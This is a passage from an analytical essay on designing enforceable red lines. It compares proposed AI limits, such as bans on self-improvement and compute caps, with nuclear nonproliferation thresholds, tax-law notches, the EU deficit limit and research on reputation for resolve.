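Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would honour a voluntary halt, because armies want many of the abilities it would forbid. The draft tries to address this with inspections, sanctions and, if those fail, disruption of the offending project, so it too relies on a similar threat. The draft's main advantage is that its threat would protect limits that both sides had signed and could measure. The drafters concede that there is no political will for such a treaty. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to Global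 Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

### The Global Call's deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a broader campaign run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, urged governments to agree on red lines "by the end of 2026", with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Hendrycks and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers endorse no particular line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. At six workshops in five countries, participants kept naming the same six areas of danger, including loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but agreeing on topics is much easier than agreeing on limits.

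One of the campaign's examples would ban AI systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. An earlier statement by Chinese and Western scientists, which Field and colleagues quote, said that no AI system should "copy or improve itself" without human approval. Adding "significantly" changes a ban on any unapproved self-improvement into a ban on some amount of it, much like changing "any use" of chemical weapons to "a whole bunch". The stricter wording is a problem too, because even small improvements would count. Both versions also allow self-improvement that a human has approved, so a company could comply by having someone sign a form.

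As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign asked for. Its organisers had suggested a more modest step for the end of the year: a UN resolution or a joint statement by willing states to open negotiations. Some governments and UN officials moved in that direction. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

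On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. That would put the deadline in late 2027. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no prohibitions in his proposal. Governments faced no penalty for missing the first deadline because the campaign had no way to impose one.

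### Precursors and speed limits in Congress

A government that regulates its own companies can avoid some of these problems, because it can send in inspectors without a rival's permission. Two American proposals from 2026 take this approach, but neither is law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with one of a list of "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Like the treaty's compute limits, the precursors let the government act before anyone has built superintelligence. But today's systems may already have some of these traits to some degree. Reason magazine objects in the title of its November article that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI". If that is right, the government would have to make companies withdraw products that people already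 use, which is compellence and harder than stopping something new. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That line would be close to the one Hendrycks proposed and would raise the same doubts about when a company has crossed it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Because this red line is on a rate, the government would not have to know which level of capability is dangerous. A company would also gain nothing by splitting a large advance into small ones, because the small ones would add up over the year. A limit on the rate would not stop superintelligence, but it would give people more time to prepare for it.

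A rate is harder to measure than a level because it depends on two measurements, each with its own error. Suppose the law let METR's time horizons double once a year, instead of every 3.6 months as they do now. If each measurement is accurate to within a factor of two, the growth between them is accurate to within a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7.

| Time between measurements | Growth allowed | Growth at the current pace | What a developer exactly at the limit might measure |
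|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2-fold | 1.8-fold | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| 6 months | 1.4-fold | 3.2-fold | 0.5 to 3.8 |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 10-fold | 0.8 to 5.3 |

After six months, the regulator could not confidently tell a company that obeyed the limit from one growing at the current pace. After a year it could, but by then the faster company would have grown by more than the limit allows in three years. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could test models more often and average out some of the error. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and at the current pace time horizons would grow 32-fold by then.

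## What to forbid: ability, the decision to build, or use

The draft treaty on superintelligence would limit computing power, one of the means of building it. A red line at fully automated AI research would apply later, when someone starts to build superintelligence. An enforcer could also allow both and punish only harmful use. Governments have faced the same choice with nuclear and chemical weapons, and each option has a serious weakness.

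| Where the line is | Salience | Visibility | Completeness | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having the means | Low unless the limit is zero. American officials misremembered Pakistan's 5 percent as 3. | Good while inspectors have access, as they had to Iran's uranium until June 2025. | Poor. The 1994 freeze on North Korea's plutonium left enrichment open. | The most: about a year under the 2015 Iran agreement. |
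| Deciding or starting to build | High in words, lower in practice. Did a full set of parts mean that Pakistan "possessed" a bomb? | Poor. Presidents certified until 1989 that Pakistan had no bomb. | Good. It covers plutonium and uranium alike. | Months at best. An American general gave Iran "several months" to make a weapon. |
| Use | High if the line covers all use, lower for "a whole bunch". | Good for large attacks. Syria's small ones took months to confirm. | Mixed. It covers any weapon used but leaves the arsenal alone. | None for the first victims, as at Ghouta. |

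As a compromise, a red line on the decision to build spares civilian industry and still comes before anyone is hurt, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the target has made that decision.

### A weapon or the capability for one

In September 2012 President Obama said of his red line that "we're not going to accept Iran having a nuclear weapon". Netanyahu wanted to stop Iran earlier, before it had the ability to build one. Hymans and Gratias (2013), in *Iran and the Nuclear Threshold*, trace the dispute to different beliefs about a country that has enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Netanyahu's position assumes that such a country practically has a bomb already, because it can build a working weapon without testing it. Obama's assumes that a country ready to build an arsenal will test a device first, and that outsiders will almost certainly detect the test.

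Netanyahu's side argued on practical grounds that nobody may be able to track the uranium once it leaves an inspected plant. Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, asked of a country that stops just short of a weapon, "how do you tell that they have not assembled?" Netanyahu's line on 20 percent uranium added a margin of a month or two.

Hymans and Gratias find Obama's belief better supported. By their count, ten countries have built nuclear weapons and only Israel put them into service without a test. (They think South Africa probably carried out a secret test in 1979.) Israel had capable scientists, reportedly had data from French tests, and had an ally willing to keep quiet. Iran's government was divided, and its politicians talked openly about the bomb. Iran also regularly tested new missiles before deploying them.

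Observers who relied on stocks of material, by contrast, have often been wrong. Japan has enough material for thousands of bombs but has built none. In the early 1990s, American officials credited North Korea with one or two bombs because of its plutonium, but its first test, in 2006, fizzled. Pakistan is a more surprising example, since many analysts date its bomb to about 1990. Hymans and Gratias quote the Pakistani physicist Samar Mubarakmand, who said that the 1998 tests were needed "to validate our design" and that Pakistan should thank India for the opportunity. He may have been justifying the tests after the fact. But if he was right, the line against testing held Pakistan back more than American experts had supposed in 1985.

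Even so, a test is an imperfect sign of a weapon. *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) describes two examples. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and both pressed it to stop, but it went on to build a handful of bombs. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably made no stockpile of weapon parts until the 1980s or early 1990s.

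The more serious problem for an enforcer is timing. Lebovic points out that a country could enrich a large amount of uranium, hide it in many places, and only then test. An attacker would then have to find all those places, whereas earlier it could have bombed a few known plants. North Korea had similarly moved its plutonium out of sight by its first test.

So Hymans and Gratias may be right about when Iran would have become a nuclear power, but Netanyahu was right that an enforcer relying on air strikes has to act earlier. A red line that forbids only the weapon itself also lets the target benefit from being close to having one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) explains that adversaries may hold back for fear that such a country will quickly build a bomb, but that being so close may also invite a preventive attack. Iran was attacked in June 2025 despite being close to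 a bomb.

### Can outsiders see a decision?

Levite and Dalton define a nuclear threshold state as one that could have at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build one. Such a state already has most of the means, so an enforcer whose red line is possession of a weapon has to watch for the decision to build it.

American intelligence on Iran shows how hard that is. In 2007 the agencies concluded that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. In March 2025 they judged that Iran was not building a weapon, which Israel disputed when it attacked that June. In June 2024, according to Noronha, American and Israeli officials had disclosed that Iran was running computer models of a nuclear weapon, and Washington reportedly sent it a private warning. A country that had decided to build a bomb would do such modelling, but so would one that only wanted to be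 able to build it faster.

A state may also not have made a decision to build a weapon that others could discover. Levite and Dalton note that leaders can disagree, change their minds or put off the choice, and that staying at the threshold appeals to them partly because it lets them do so. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic agency, compared the country's nuclear capabilities to the parts of a car. He said Iran had made the engine and the gearbox, but each served its own purpose.

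Building a bomb is also gradual. A state designs the device, casts and shapes the metal, makes the other parts and assembles them, and it can pause at any stage. In the early 1990s Pakistan reportedly kept the uranium cores of its weapons apart from the rest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to "manufacture" nuclear weapons but does not define the word. The IAEA has no routine mandate to investigate weapon design.

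Israel and India took advantage of such loose wording. Israel promised that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In November 1968 its ambassador in Washington, Yitzhak Rabin, said that an untested and unannounced weapon would not count as introduced, but American officials thought that possession alone would. The following year President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an understanding that the United States would tolerate an Israeli bomb as long as Israel did not acknowledge it. This moved the limit from having a weapon to announcing one, which let Israel keep its promise word for word.

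India called its 1974 nuclear explosion "peaceful". The label had some plausibility at the time, because people were seriously discussing the use of nuclear explosions for digging. The treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America permits peaceful explosions with devices "similar to those used in nuclear weapons". Governments reacted much more mildly in 1974 than in 1998, when India tested openly for military purposes. Lebovic doubts that the label would work for Iran, which has invested heavily in missiles and has always denied wanting a bomb.

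Washington knew roughly what Israel had, but the word "introduce" let it avoid a quarrel it did not want with an ally. South Korea's insistence in 2017 that North Korea had not "completed" its missile was similarly convenient.

### Intent behind the indicators

Because a decision to build is hard to see, governments set limits on things they can count. Lebovic argues that this hides their real disagreement, which is about what the target wants. Japan and South Korea have more advanced nuclear industries than Iran, yet nobody threatens to bomb them. When people argue about how many centrifuges or kilograms of enriched uranium to allow Iran, those who believe it would use a bomb for aggression want an early line, and those who think it has little use for a bomb are content with a late one.

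Lebovic finds the same pattern in the Cold War. Americans argued for decades about which side's missiles and warheads gave it an advantage. The argument faded when they changed their minds about Soviet aims, although the Soviet arsenal had not changed much.

This is a convincing account of why experts with the same figures disagree. But intent would make a poor red line, because neither side could prove whether the target had crossed it. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials were so sure that Saddam Hussein was hiding weapons that they accepted weak evidence. Lebovic concedes that intentions are hard to read and can change. They can change faster than a country can build an enrichment plant, which is a reason to limit the capabilities even of a government that seems harmless today.

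Intent matters more in choosing whom to threaten and how early. The limit itself still has to rest on something both sides can observe.

### Giving a smooth scale an edge

An enforcer that chooses to limit the means can try to turn the continuous quantity into something closer to a yes-or-no question. The simplest way is a total ban. If all uranium enrichment is banned, for example, inspectors who find any deliberate enrichment don't need to measure its level. But a total ban requires the target to give up the most, including civilian uses, and the longer its program has run, the more it has to give up. The enforcer also has to search for plants of any size and explain why Iran may not enrich uranium when Japan may.

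Requiring zero at one site is a smaller demand than requiring it everywhere. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran allowed no uranium in the centrifuges at Fordow, so any enrichment there would have been an obvious violation.

The enforcer can instead tie its threat to a visible act, such as expelling inspectors, leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty or opening a new plant. Such an act happens on a particular day, and the target can't do it gradually. But how much warning the enforcer gets depends on the material the target has already stockpiled. In the earlier calculation for Iran, a plant needed about 20 weeks to produce a bomb's worth of uranium if it started with uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, but only nine days if it started at 60 percent. A red line on the act is therefore of little use unless the stockpile is also limited.

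An act can also have more than one explanation. Iran's refusal to readmit inspectors could mean that it is hiding a weapons programme or that it fears another attack. Casting uranium metal has fewer innocent explanations, as Levite and Dalton note, but a state can do it indoors and late in the process.

Another method lets the quantity grow but requires the target to declare each step in advance. A single undeclared centrifuge then breaks the rule, however little it adds. The target has to accept intrusive inspections, and a clerical mistake can look like cheating. The enforcer has to accept whatever growth the target declares. Levite and Dalton warn that a state can use inspectors' reports to document its progress towards the threshold and present that progress as legitimate.

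The two sides can also agree on a gap between what is permitted and what brings punishment. As with nuclear tests, if measurements are accurate to within a factor of K, making accusations only when a measurement exceeds K times the permitted level keeps the risk of a false accusation to 2.5 percent. To keep a violator's chance of escaping equally low, the forbidden level has to be K times that accusation threshold, or K² times the permitted level.

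| Accuracy of the estimate | Permitted test | Accusation line | Forbidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 150 kilotons | 300 kilotons | 600 kilotons |
| Factor of 1.3 | 150 kilotons | 195 kilotons | about 250 kilotons |

Leaving a gap means that either the target stays well below what the enforcer could accept or the enforcer tolerates more than it would like. A gap from 5 to 20 percent enrichment would be wide enough that nobody could mistake a large stock at one level for a stock at the other. But a target that crossed it with a bomb's worth of uranium would cut the remaining enrichment time at the same plant from about 16 weeks to five. Enrichment is also continuous within the gap, so a target could cross it gradually unless smaller penalties applied along the way.

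### What AI rules forbid

Most national rules on AI forbid uses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found 127 prohibitions in the laws, guidelines, strategies and unpassed bills they collected for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. The documents came from nineteen countries and territories and the European Union, none of which hosts a developer of the most advanced models.

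| What the rule forbids | Number | Share that are binding | Share that name a way to detect breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A use | 90 | About half | About half |
| An ability | 24 | A fifth | Two-fifths |
| A harmful outcome | 13 | Not given separately | Not given separately |

That makes roughly 45 binding bans on uses and five on abilities. None of the 127 takes effect at a stated level of ability.

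The international debate is mostly about abilities. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists agreed in Beijing, says that no AI system should be "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious losses. Schwab and colleagues explain that such lines are attractive because a regulator can test for an ability before a model's release, but can punish misuse only after it happens.

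The survey does not show that governments compared the two approaches and preferred bans on use. The places it covers cannot easily control how companies abroad build their models, but they can punish people who misuse those models at home. Legislators could also borrow wording from criminal law and online safety rules. The survey leaves out the United States, China and all military rules, where the balance may be different.

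Bans on use work reasonably well for harms that occur in many separate cases, such as scraping photographs to build face-recognition databases, because the authorities can punish early offenders and deter some of the rest. They work badly when the first case could kill thousands of people. In the most dangerous areas, Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Ordinary criminal law already forbids making nerve gas, with or without AI, so the main thing missing is a limit on models that can help people make it.

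Even rules on the same danger are hard to compare. To prevent loss of control, documents from the United Arab Emirates say that AI must not hurt or deceive people on its own, New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a way to switch systems off, and India asks for human approval of critical actions. More than half of all the prohibitions do not specify who would notice a breach. Of the 39 absolute bans, which should stand out most, 27 specify no means of detection.

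IDAIS also wants governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing or ability, so developers would have to declare them. The start of a large training run is probably the nearest thing in AI to a visible decision to build. But a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it, whereas a state that casts a uranium core knows what it is making. A ban on an ability may therefore take effect only once the model exists, and testing the model before release would be too late if the company was already using it internally.

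## Exact rules or flexible standards

An enforcer has to decide how exactly to define what it forbids. A bright-line rule fixes its content in advance ("55 miles an hour"), while a standard leaves somebody to judge the conduct afterwards ("a reasonable speed"). The 5 percent limit on Pakistan's enrichment and the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests were rules, and "too close for comfort" was a standard.

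### When a rule is worth writing

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) argues that a rule usually takes more work to write than a standard, because lawmakers have to settle in advance which conduct is harmful. With a standard, each person who wants to obey it and each judge who applies it has to do some of that work later. People are also more likely to act on a rule when it is easier to find out what it requires.

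Suppose a rule takes 1,000 units of effort to write and 2 to apply to each case, while a standard takes 100 to write and 20 to apply. With n cases, the rule is cheaper overall when

1,000 + 2n < 100 + 20n

which means more than 50 cases. Speeding happens millions of times a year, and one driver at 70 miles an hour is much like another, so it pays to write a speed limit. If the cases differed so much that each kind needed its own clause, the rule would take far more work to write, and a standard could be cheaper even for common conduct.

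Whether a nuclear weapons programme calls for a rule or a standard depends on what counts as a case. A standard seems better if each programme is one case, since few states have one and no two are alike. But the IAEA reported on Iran's uranium every three months for years, and each report covered much the same questions. If each report is a case, the cases are frequent and similar, so the negotiators of 2015 had good reason to write rules. AI is harder to classify. A few companies release perhaps a few dozen advanced models a year, each differs from the last, and nobody knows which level of ability is dangerous. An accurate rule would take enormous effort to write and might soon be out of date, though a rough one would be easy to write.

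The enforcer also hopes never to punish anyone, so its main concern is that the target knows beforehand where punishment begins, rather than cost. This favours rules. Ordinary standards become clearer as courts decide cases, so after enough rulings drivers know roughly what a reasonable speed is. Nuclear crises are too rare to clarify a standard this way, and each clarification might take a war. Standards therefore stay vague longest for rare conduct, which is where Kaplow's cost argument recommends them.

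### Smooth and bumpy penalties

How precisely a law defines a line is separate from how much changes when someone crosses it. In a 2014 article, the law professor Adam Kolber called a law "smooth" if a gradual change in conduct brings a gradual change in consequences, and "bumpy" if a small change in conduct sometimes makes no difference and sometimes makes a drastic one. Kolber's *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016) gives the example of Arkansas, where someone who sells drugs within 1,000 feet of a school may get ten extra years in prison, but someone who sells them at 1,001 feet gets none.

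Both rules and standards can be smooth or bumpy:

| | Bumpy | Smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | $100 for driving above 60 miles an hour | $10 for each mile an hour above 60 |
| Standard | $100 for driving at an unsafe speed | A fine that rises with the danger |

A red line backed by air strikes is about as bumpy as a law can be, meaning that a small change in conduct brings a large change in penalty. This makes an arbitrary number more troublesome. Kolber (2021) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that a small mistake in placing a bumpy line can distort the outcome enormously. Suppose a speed limit should be 60 and lawmakers set it at 58. A driver at 59 wrongly pays $100 under a flat fine but only $10 under a graduated one. Likewise, if the penalty for the first extra percentage point of enrichment were small, it would hardly matter whether the limit were 4, 5 or 6 percent.

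Kolber accepts that some jumps are justified, because they can make cases easier to decide, limit officials' discretion and give people clear notice. He also concedes that small increases in a sentence may fail to deter if nobody notices them. Even so, he thinks criminal law is bumpier than it needs to be. Fox and Goldin (2020) similarly find in *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* that tax authorities could often replace a sharp line with a sliding scale.

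A tax authority can charge any sum, but an enforcer that relies on bombing has fewer sizes of penalty to choose from. A large jump in punishment makes most sense when the harm also jumps, as when a state completes its first bomb or a company publishes a dangerous model that it can't take back. The harm rises smoothly between 5 and 6 percent uranium enrichment, so a jump there is justified only if the enforcer has no smaller penalties, or if the target might accept a small penalty and cross the line anyway.

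### How taxpayers behave near a threshold

Tax records offer unusually good evidence of how people respond to a jump. In the late 2000s, Pakistan taxed each person's whole income at the rate for their bracket, so entering a higher bracket raised the tax on every rupee, including those below the cutoff. Suppose the rate rose from 10 to 12 percent above 500,000 rupees. Someone who earned exactly 500,000 would keep 450,000. Someone who earned one rupee more would keep about 440,000, and would have to earn about 511,400 to keep 450,000 again. Anyone earning between 500,000 and 511,400 could therefore take home more by working less.

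In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Kleven and Waseem used these jumps to measure how strongly people respond to taxes and how many fail to respond. They compared the number of taxpayers at each income near a cutoff with the number expected without the jump. An earlier version, *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (2012), drew on the records of everyone who filed a personal return from 2006 to 2008. Taxpayers bunched just below every cutoff and were scarce just above it. The bunching was much stronger among the self-employed, who can more easily change or hide what they earn.

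In the income ranges where earning less would have left people with more after tax, about 90 percent of wage earners and 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed did not respond. Kleven and Waseem estimate that without this inertia, bunching would have been ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed. People who had filed returns before made this mistake less often, so ignorance of the tax schedule probably explains much of it.

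In 2008, a reform let wage earners choose a schedule in which the tax bill rose without jumps. Bunching disappeared at the cutoffs where the jump was removed. This is good evidence that a smooth penalty removes much of the incentive to cluster at a cutoff.

Evidence from companies complicates this conclusion. Companies paid either a tax on profits or a tax on sales, whichever was larger, and the two were equal when profits were 1.43 percent of sales. The tax owed did not jump at that point, but Waseem's *Essays on taxation in limited tax capacity environment* shows that companies crowded around it. The crowding disappeared in 2008, when the government suspended the sales tax, and moved to 2.86 percent in 2010, when the government doubled the old rate. Waseem attributes most of this to companies misreporting their costs. A smooth penalty may therefore fail to prevent crowding when those subject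 to it can easily adjust the figures they report.

Governments and AI companies employ people to read limits closely, so they probably behave more like the best-informed taxpayers than the average wage earner. In 2012 and 2013, for example, Iran kept its stock of uranium enriched to 20 percent below Netanyahu's line by converting the excess to oxide. An enforcer should expect the target to end up just inside the line, and should set the line where that outcome is acceptable.

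### Europe's 3 percent

The European Union's limit on budget deficits shows what can happen to an arbitrary number when those who enforce it are also subject to it. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set a threshold of 3 percent of GDP for each member's annual deficit. The figure came from an office in the French finance ministry in 1981, according to ENSAE's *The 3% and European public finance criteria*. Guy Abeille, an economist who worked there, later said choosing it took "less than an hour" and involved no "theoretical reflection" (CounterPunch's *How Europe's Budget Straightjacket was Born* (2014)). When a journalist asked about the number's origins, a European Commission spokesperson called it "not really scientific", as Bruxelles2 reports in *The 3% bar*.

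The number does have a rationale of sorts, because it fits the treaty's other threshold, a public debt of 60 percent of GDP. VoxEU's *Maastricht values* gives the relation

change in b = d − gb

where b is debt and d the deficit, both as shares of GDP, and g is the growth of GDP before allowing for inflation. With growth of 5 percent, a country with a debt of 60 percent keeps it steady by running a deficit of 3 percent. With growth of 3 percent, it would have to keep its deficit to 1.8.

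By November 2003 both France and Germany had budget deficits over 3 percent of GDP for the second year running. The Commission recommended the next step towards sanctions, but the member states' finance ministers refused to take it. France and Germany could not vote on their own cases, but each could vote on the other's. Portugal, a much smaller country, had made painful cuts after the same procedure began against it in 2002. The Commission took the ministers to the EU's Court of Justice. In 2004 the court annulled their decision to suspend the procedure but held that they had no duty to approve the next step.

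Leniency was reasonable, since Germany's economy had barely grown for two years and deep cuts might have made things worse. But the ministers granted it to the two largest economies in the euro, so it looked like favouritism. The 3 percent limit was easier to set aside because nobody could say what harm begins there. The two countries' power probably mattered more, and a better-founded limit might not have been enforced either.

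### Does tax law do without standards?

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend some ambiguity in threats over AI, use tax law to warn against exact rules. They say it is almost the only part of the law that avoids terms such as "reasonable", and call it "particularly fragile".

Tax law does not consist only of exact rules. Temple Law School's *Tax is Not All Rules* argues that many tax provisions that sound like rules are standards. Tax authorities also have to distinguish debt from equity and employees from independent contractors. Weisbach's *Line Drawing, Doctrine, and Efficiency in the Tax Law* treats these as problems of drawing lines using legal doctrine, which is notoriously messy.

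American tax law uses a standard to protect its rules. Under the economic-substance doctrine, a court can disregard a transaction that satisfies the letter of the law but does nothing except save tax. The doctrine grew out of a 1935 Supreme Court case, which Evelyn Gregory lost even though she had followed the steps in the statute. She had set up a company, used it to pass shares to herself at a lower tax rate, and dissolved it, all within a week. Congress wrote the doctrine into law in 2010. A transaction to which the doctrine applies must now meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose, both apart from its effect on federal income tax.

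So Hendrycks and Khoja chose a poor example, but the doctrine supports their broader point, because courts and Congress found exact rules alone too easy to get around. However, the doctrine only supplements exact tax rates, and much of what happens near a threshold would fall outside it. For example, someone who turns down work to stay in a lower bracket really has earned less, so no court could call that a sham.

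An agreement could count towards the limit any uranium that the target could restore to usable form within, say, six months. Such a clause could have covered Iran's uranium oxide, which Iran could probably have converted back within weeks. But somebody would have to estimate how long the conversion takes.

### When the enforcer is also the judge

Gregory argued her case before judges who had no stake in the result, and taxpayers after her could read their reasons. Between states, the enforcer often decides for itself whether the target has violated a standard. In November 2002 the UN Security Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and warned of "serious consequences", but defined neither phrase. The following March the United States and Britain decided that Iraq's conduct justified an invasion, while France and Russia said only the Council could authorise one.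 No court ruled on the question before the invasion. When the invaders failed to find the weapons they said Iraq had, the standard looked to many people like a pretext.

A target that expects this has less reason to comply, because it can't prove that it has complied. A numerical limit protects it better. When Trump left the Iran agreement in 2018, Iran could point to inspectors' reports that its stock was below the limit of 300 kilograms. That made clear who had broken the deal, which probably made other governments less willing to help restore UN sanctions in 2020, although it did not prevent the withdrawal.

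When a red line is an exact number, the target may treat everything below it as permitted. This is a bigger problem when activity just below the line is itself dangerous. Under the 2015 limits, a fully compliant Iran was about a year from having enough material for a bomb, so an enforcer could tolerate Iran staying right at the limit. But a threat that applied only at 90 percent enrichment let Iran stockpile uranium enriched to 60 percent. In that case, a standard covering any rapid approach to a bomb would have permitted less.

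### A number first, then a judgment

Some laws combine the two, using a number to trigger a review in which officials apply a standard. The EU's AI law, for example, presumes that a model above a certain training compute poses systemic risks. The EU's deficit limit is similar. Corbett (1996), in *EU 3per cent 'limit' on budget deficit is a fallacy*, called 3 percent "merely a reference value". A country above it faces an evaluation, which must consider public investment and the state of the economy.

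The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which spelled out how and when the treaty's sanctions would apply, limited this judgment by adding more numerical thresholds. According to CVCE, a research centre on European integration, a country whose economy had shrunk by more than 2 percent would escape sanctions, while one whose economy had shrunk by less than 0.75 percent could not plead exceptional circumstances. The ministers would use their judgment only when the decline was between those two figures.

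The earlier figures can help show when the mixed design is worthwhile. Suppose writing a rough number and a standard takes 300 units in total, since a mistake in the number leads only to a needless or missed review. Checking the number takes 2 units per case, and one case in ten then goes to a review that takes 20 units.

| Number of cases | Rule alone | Standard alone | Number, then standard |
|---|---|---|---|
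| 10 | 1,020 | 300 | 340 |
| 100 | 1,200 | 2,100 | 700 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 20,100 | 4,300 |

The mixed design is cheapest for 13 to 349 cases. Twenty years of quarterly reports on a nuclear programme would fall in that range, as would several years of advanced AI models.

These calculations omit some weaknesses of the design. A target that stays just below the number avoids review. The rules can give reviewers power to look below it, but then the target again has to fear a pretext. Reviews also take time, which matters little for a budget deficit but a lot for a data centre that could complete a forbidden training run in hours. Reviewers may also have their own reasons to find nothing wrong, as the French and German cases showed.

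An enforcer can reduce these problems by deciding in advance who will judge, how long they have, and what happens if they do nothing. The EU tried this in 2011 by reversing the vote on fines for euro countries, much as snapback reversed the vote on sanctions. A fine that the Commission recommends now takes effect unless a large majority of ministers rejects it. In 2016 Spain and Portugal became liable to fines for failing to correct their deficits, but the Commission recommended that they pay nothing.

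## What backing down costs, abroad and at home

When the European Commission recommended no fines for Spain and Portugal in 2016, it gave other governments some reason to expect the same leniency. If an enforcer lets a crossing pass, other countries may decide that its next threat is empty too, and voters may turn against a leader who made a threat and did nothing. Fear of losing credibility abroad and support at home can make an enforcer carry out a threat it would rather drop, so the larger these losses are, the more believable a red line should be. Political scientists have argued for decades about how large they are. Most of their evidence comes from cases in which everybody could see that one side had backed down, but this is often hard to see when the limit is a number on a continuous scale.

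### The case against fighting for reputation

A state's reputation for resolve is what others believe about its willingness to carry out threats, based on its past conduct. Credibility is others' judgement of whether a government will keep its commitments, as Good Authority explains. A state with a poor reputation can still make a credible threat if it clearly cares about the issue and has the forces to act.

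Schelling wrote in *Arms and Influence* that the United States had lost thirty thousand dead in Korea to save face, and that this was "undoubtedly worth it" because it affected how Soviet leaders would expect the United States to act elsewhere.

Two books dispute this. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer drew on psychology and on European crises before the First World War to argue that people tend to explain an opponent's unwelcome behaviour by its character and its welcome behaviour by its circumstances. A rival that stands firm therefore looks tough, but one that backs down looks as if it had no choice on that occasion, so its adversaries do not come to think of it as weak.

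In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how German leaders judged Britain and France in the 1930s, and how American and British leaders judged the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He found that they discussed the other side's present power and interests, but hardly ever its record of backing down. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet Western officials kept taking his threats seriously. Critics of Press often quote Hitler, who told his generals in August 1939 that he had seen his enemies at Munich and they were "little worms". But in the same speech, Hitler argued that Britain and France were too poorly armed to help Poland.

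### What two centuries of disputes show

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) argues that sceptics looked for the effects of reputation at the wrong time. Once a crisis begins, leaders mostly discuss new information, such as troop movements. They may not mention the other side's past conduct because it has already shaped their view of how much that side cares. The effect of past conduct should be clearest earlier, when a leader is deciding whether to start a dispute. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, for example, its foreign minister reasoned from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would negotiate rather than fight.

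The objection is fair, but it makes reputation harder to rule out, because silence about the past no longer counts as evidence against it. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo therefore used statistics. Their data set lists 2,332 military incidents between states from 1816 to 2001, including threats. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other. A country got a bad record if it had yielded without using force, and a good record if it had fought and won. Either record counted fully the following year and faded to nothing over ten years. They controlled for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes the country had recently been in.

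| Comparison | Difference in the risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out the country it yielded to | About 60 percent higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory for ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50 percent higher |

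The risk was much the same whether or not the leader who had yielded was still in office.

These are large differences in a small risk. Suppose 100 countries each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of challenging a state in a given year. The state then has about a 10 percent chance of facing at least one challenge. If yielding makes each country 60 percent more likely to challenge it, that chance rises to about 15 percent. That increase would be a poor reason to fight a major war. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make a similar point in *What American Credibility Myth?*, a 2016 article for War on the Rocks, where they call losses like those in Korea "an exorbitant price" for reputation now that the United States has no rival like the Soviet Union.

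States that yield may also differ from others in ways not recorded in the data. A government whose army is collapsing may yield and then attract challenges because of that weakness. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found an effect of yielding when they compared each pair of countries only with itself in other years. This comparison rules out lasting differences between countries as the explanation, but not a recent decline in one of them.

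They wanted episodes from which observers could draw only one conclusion, so they counted only outright capitulations as yielding, not stalemates or compromises. This choice matters most for limits on continuous quantities. An enforcer that ignores a rise from 5 to 6 percent enrichment has not capitulated in this sense, so their figures are of little help in estimating what it loses.

### Where the argument stands

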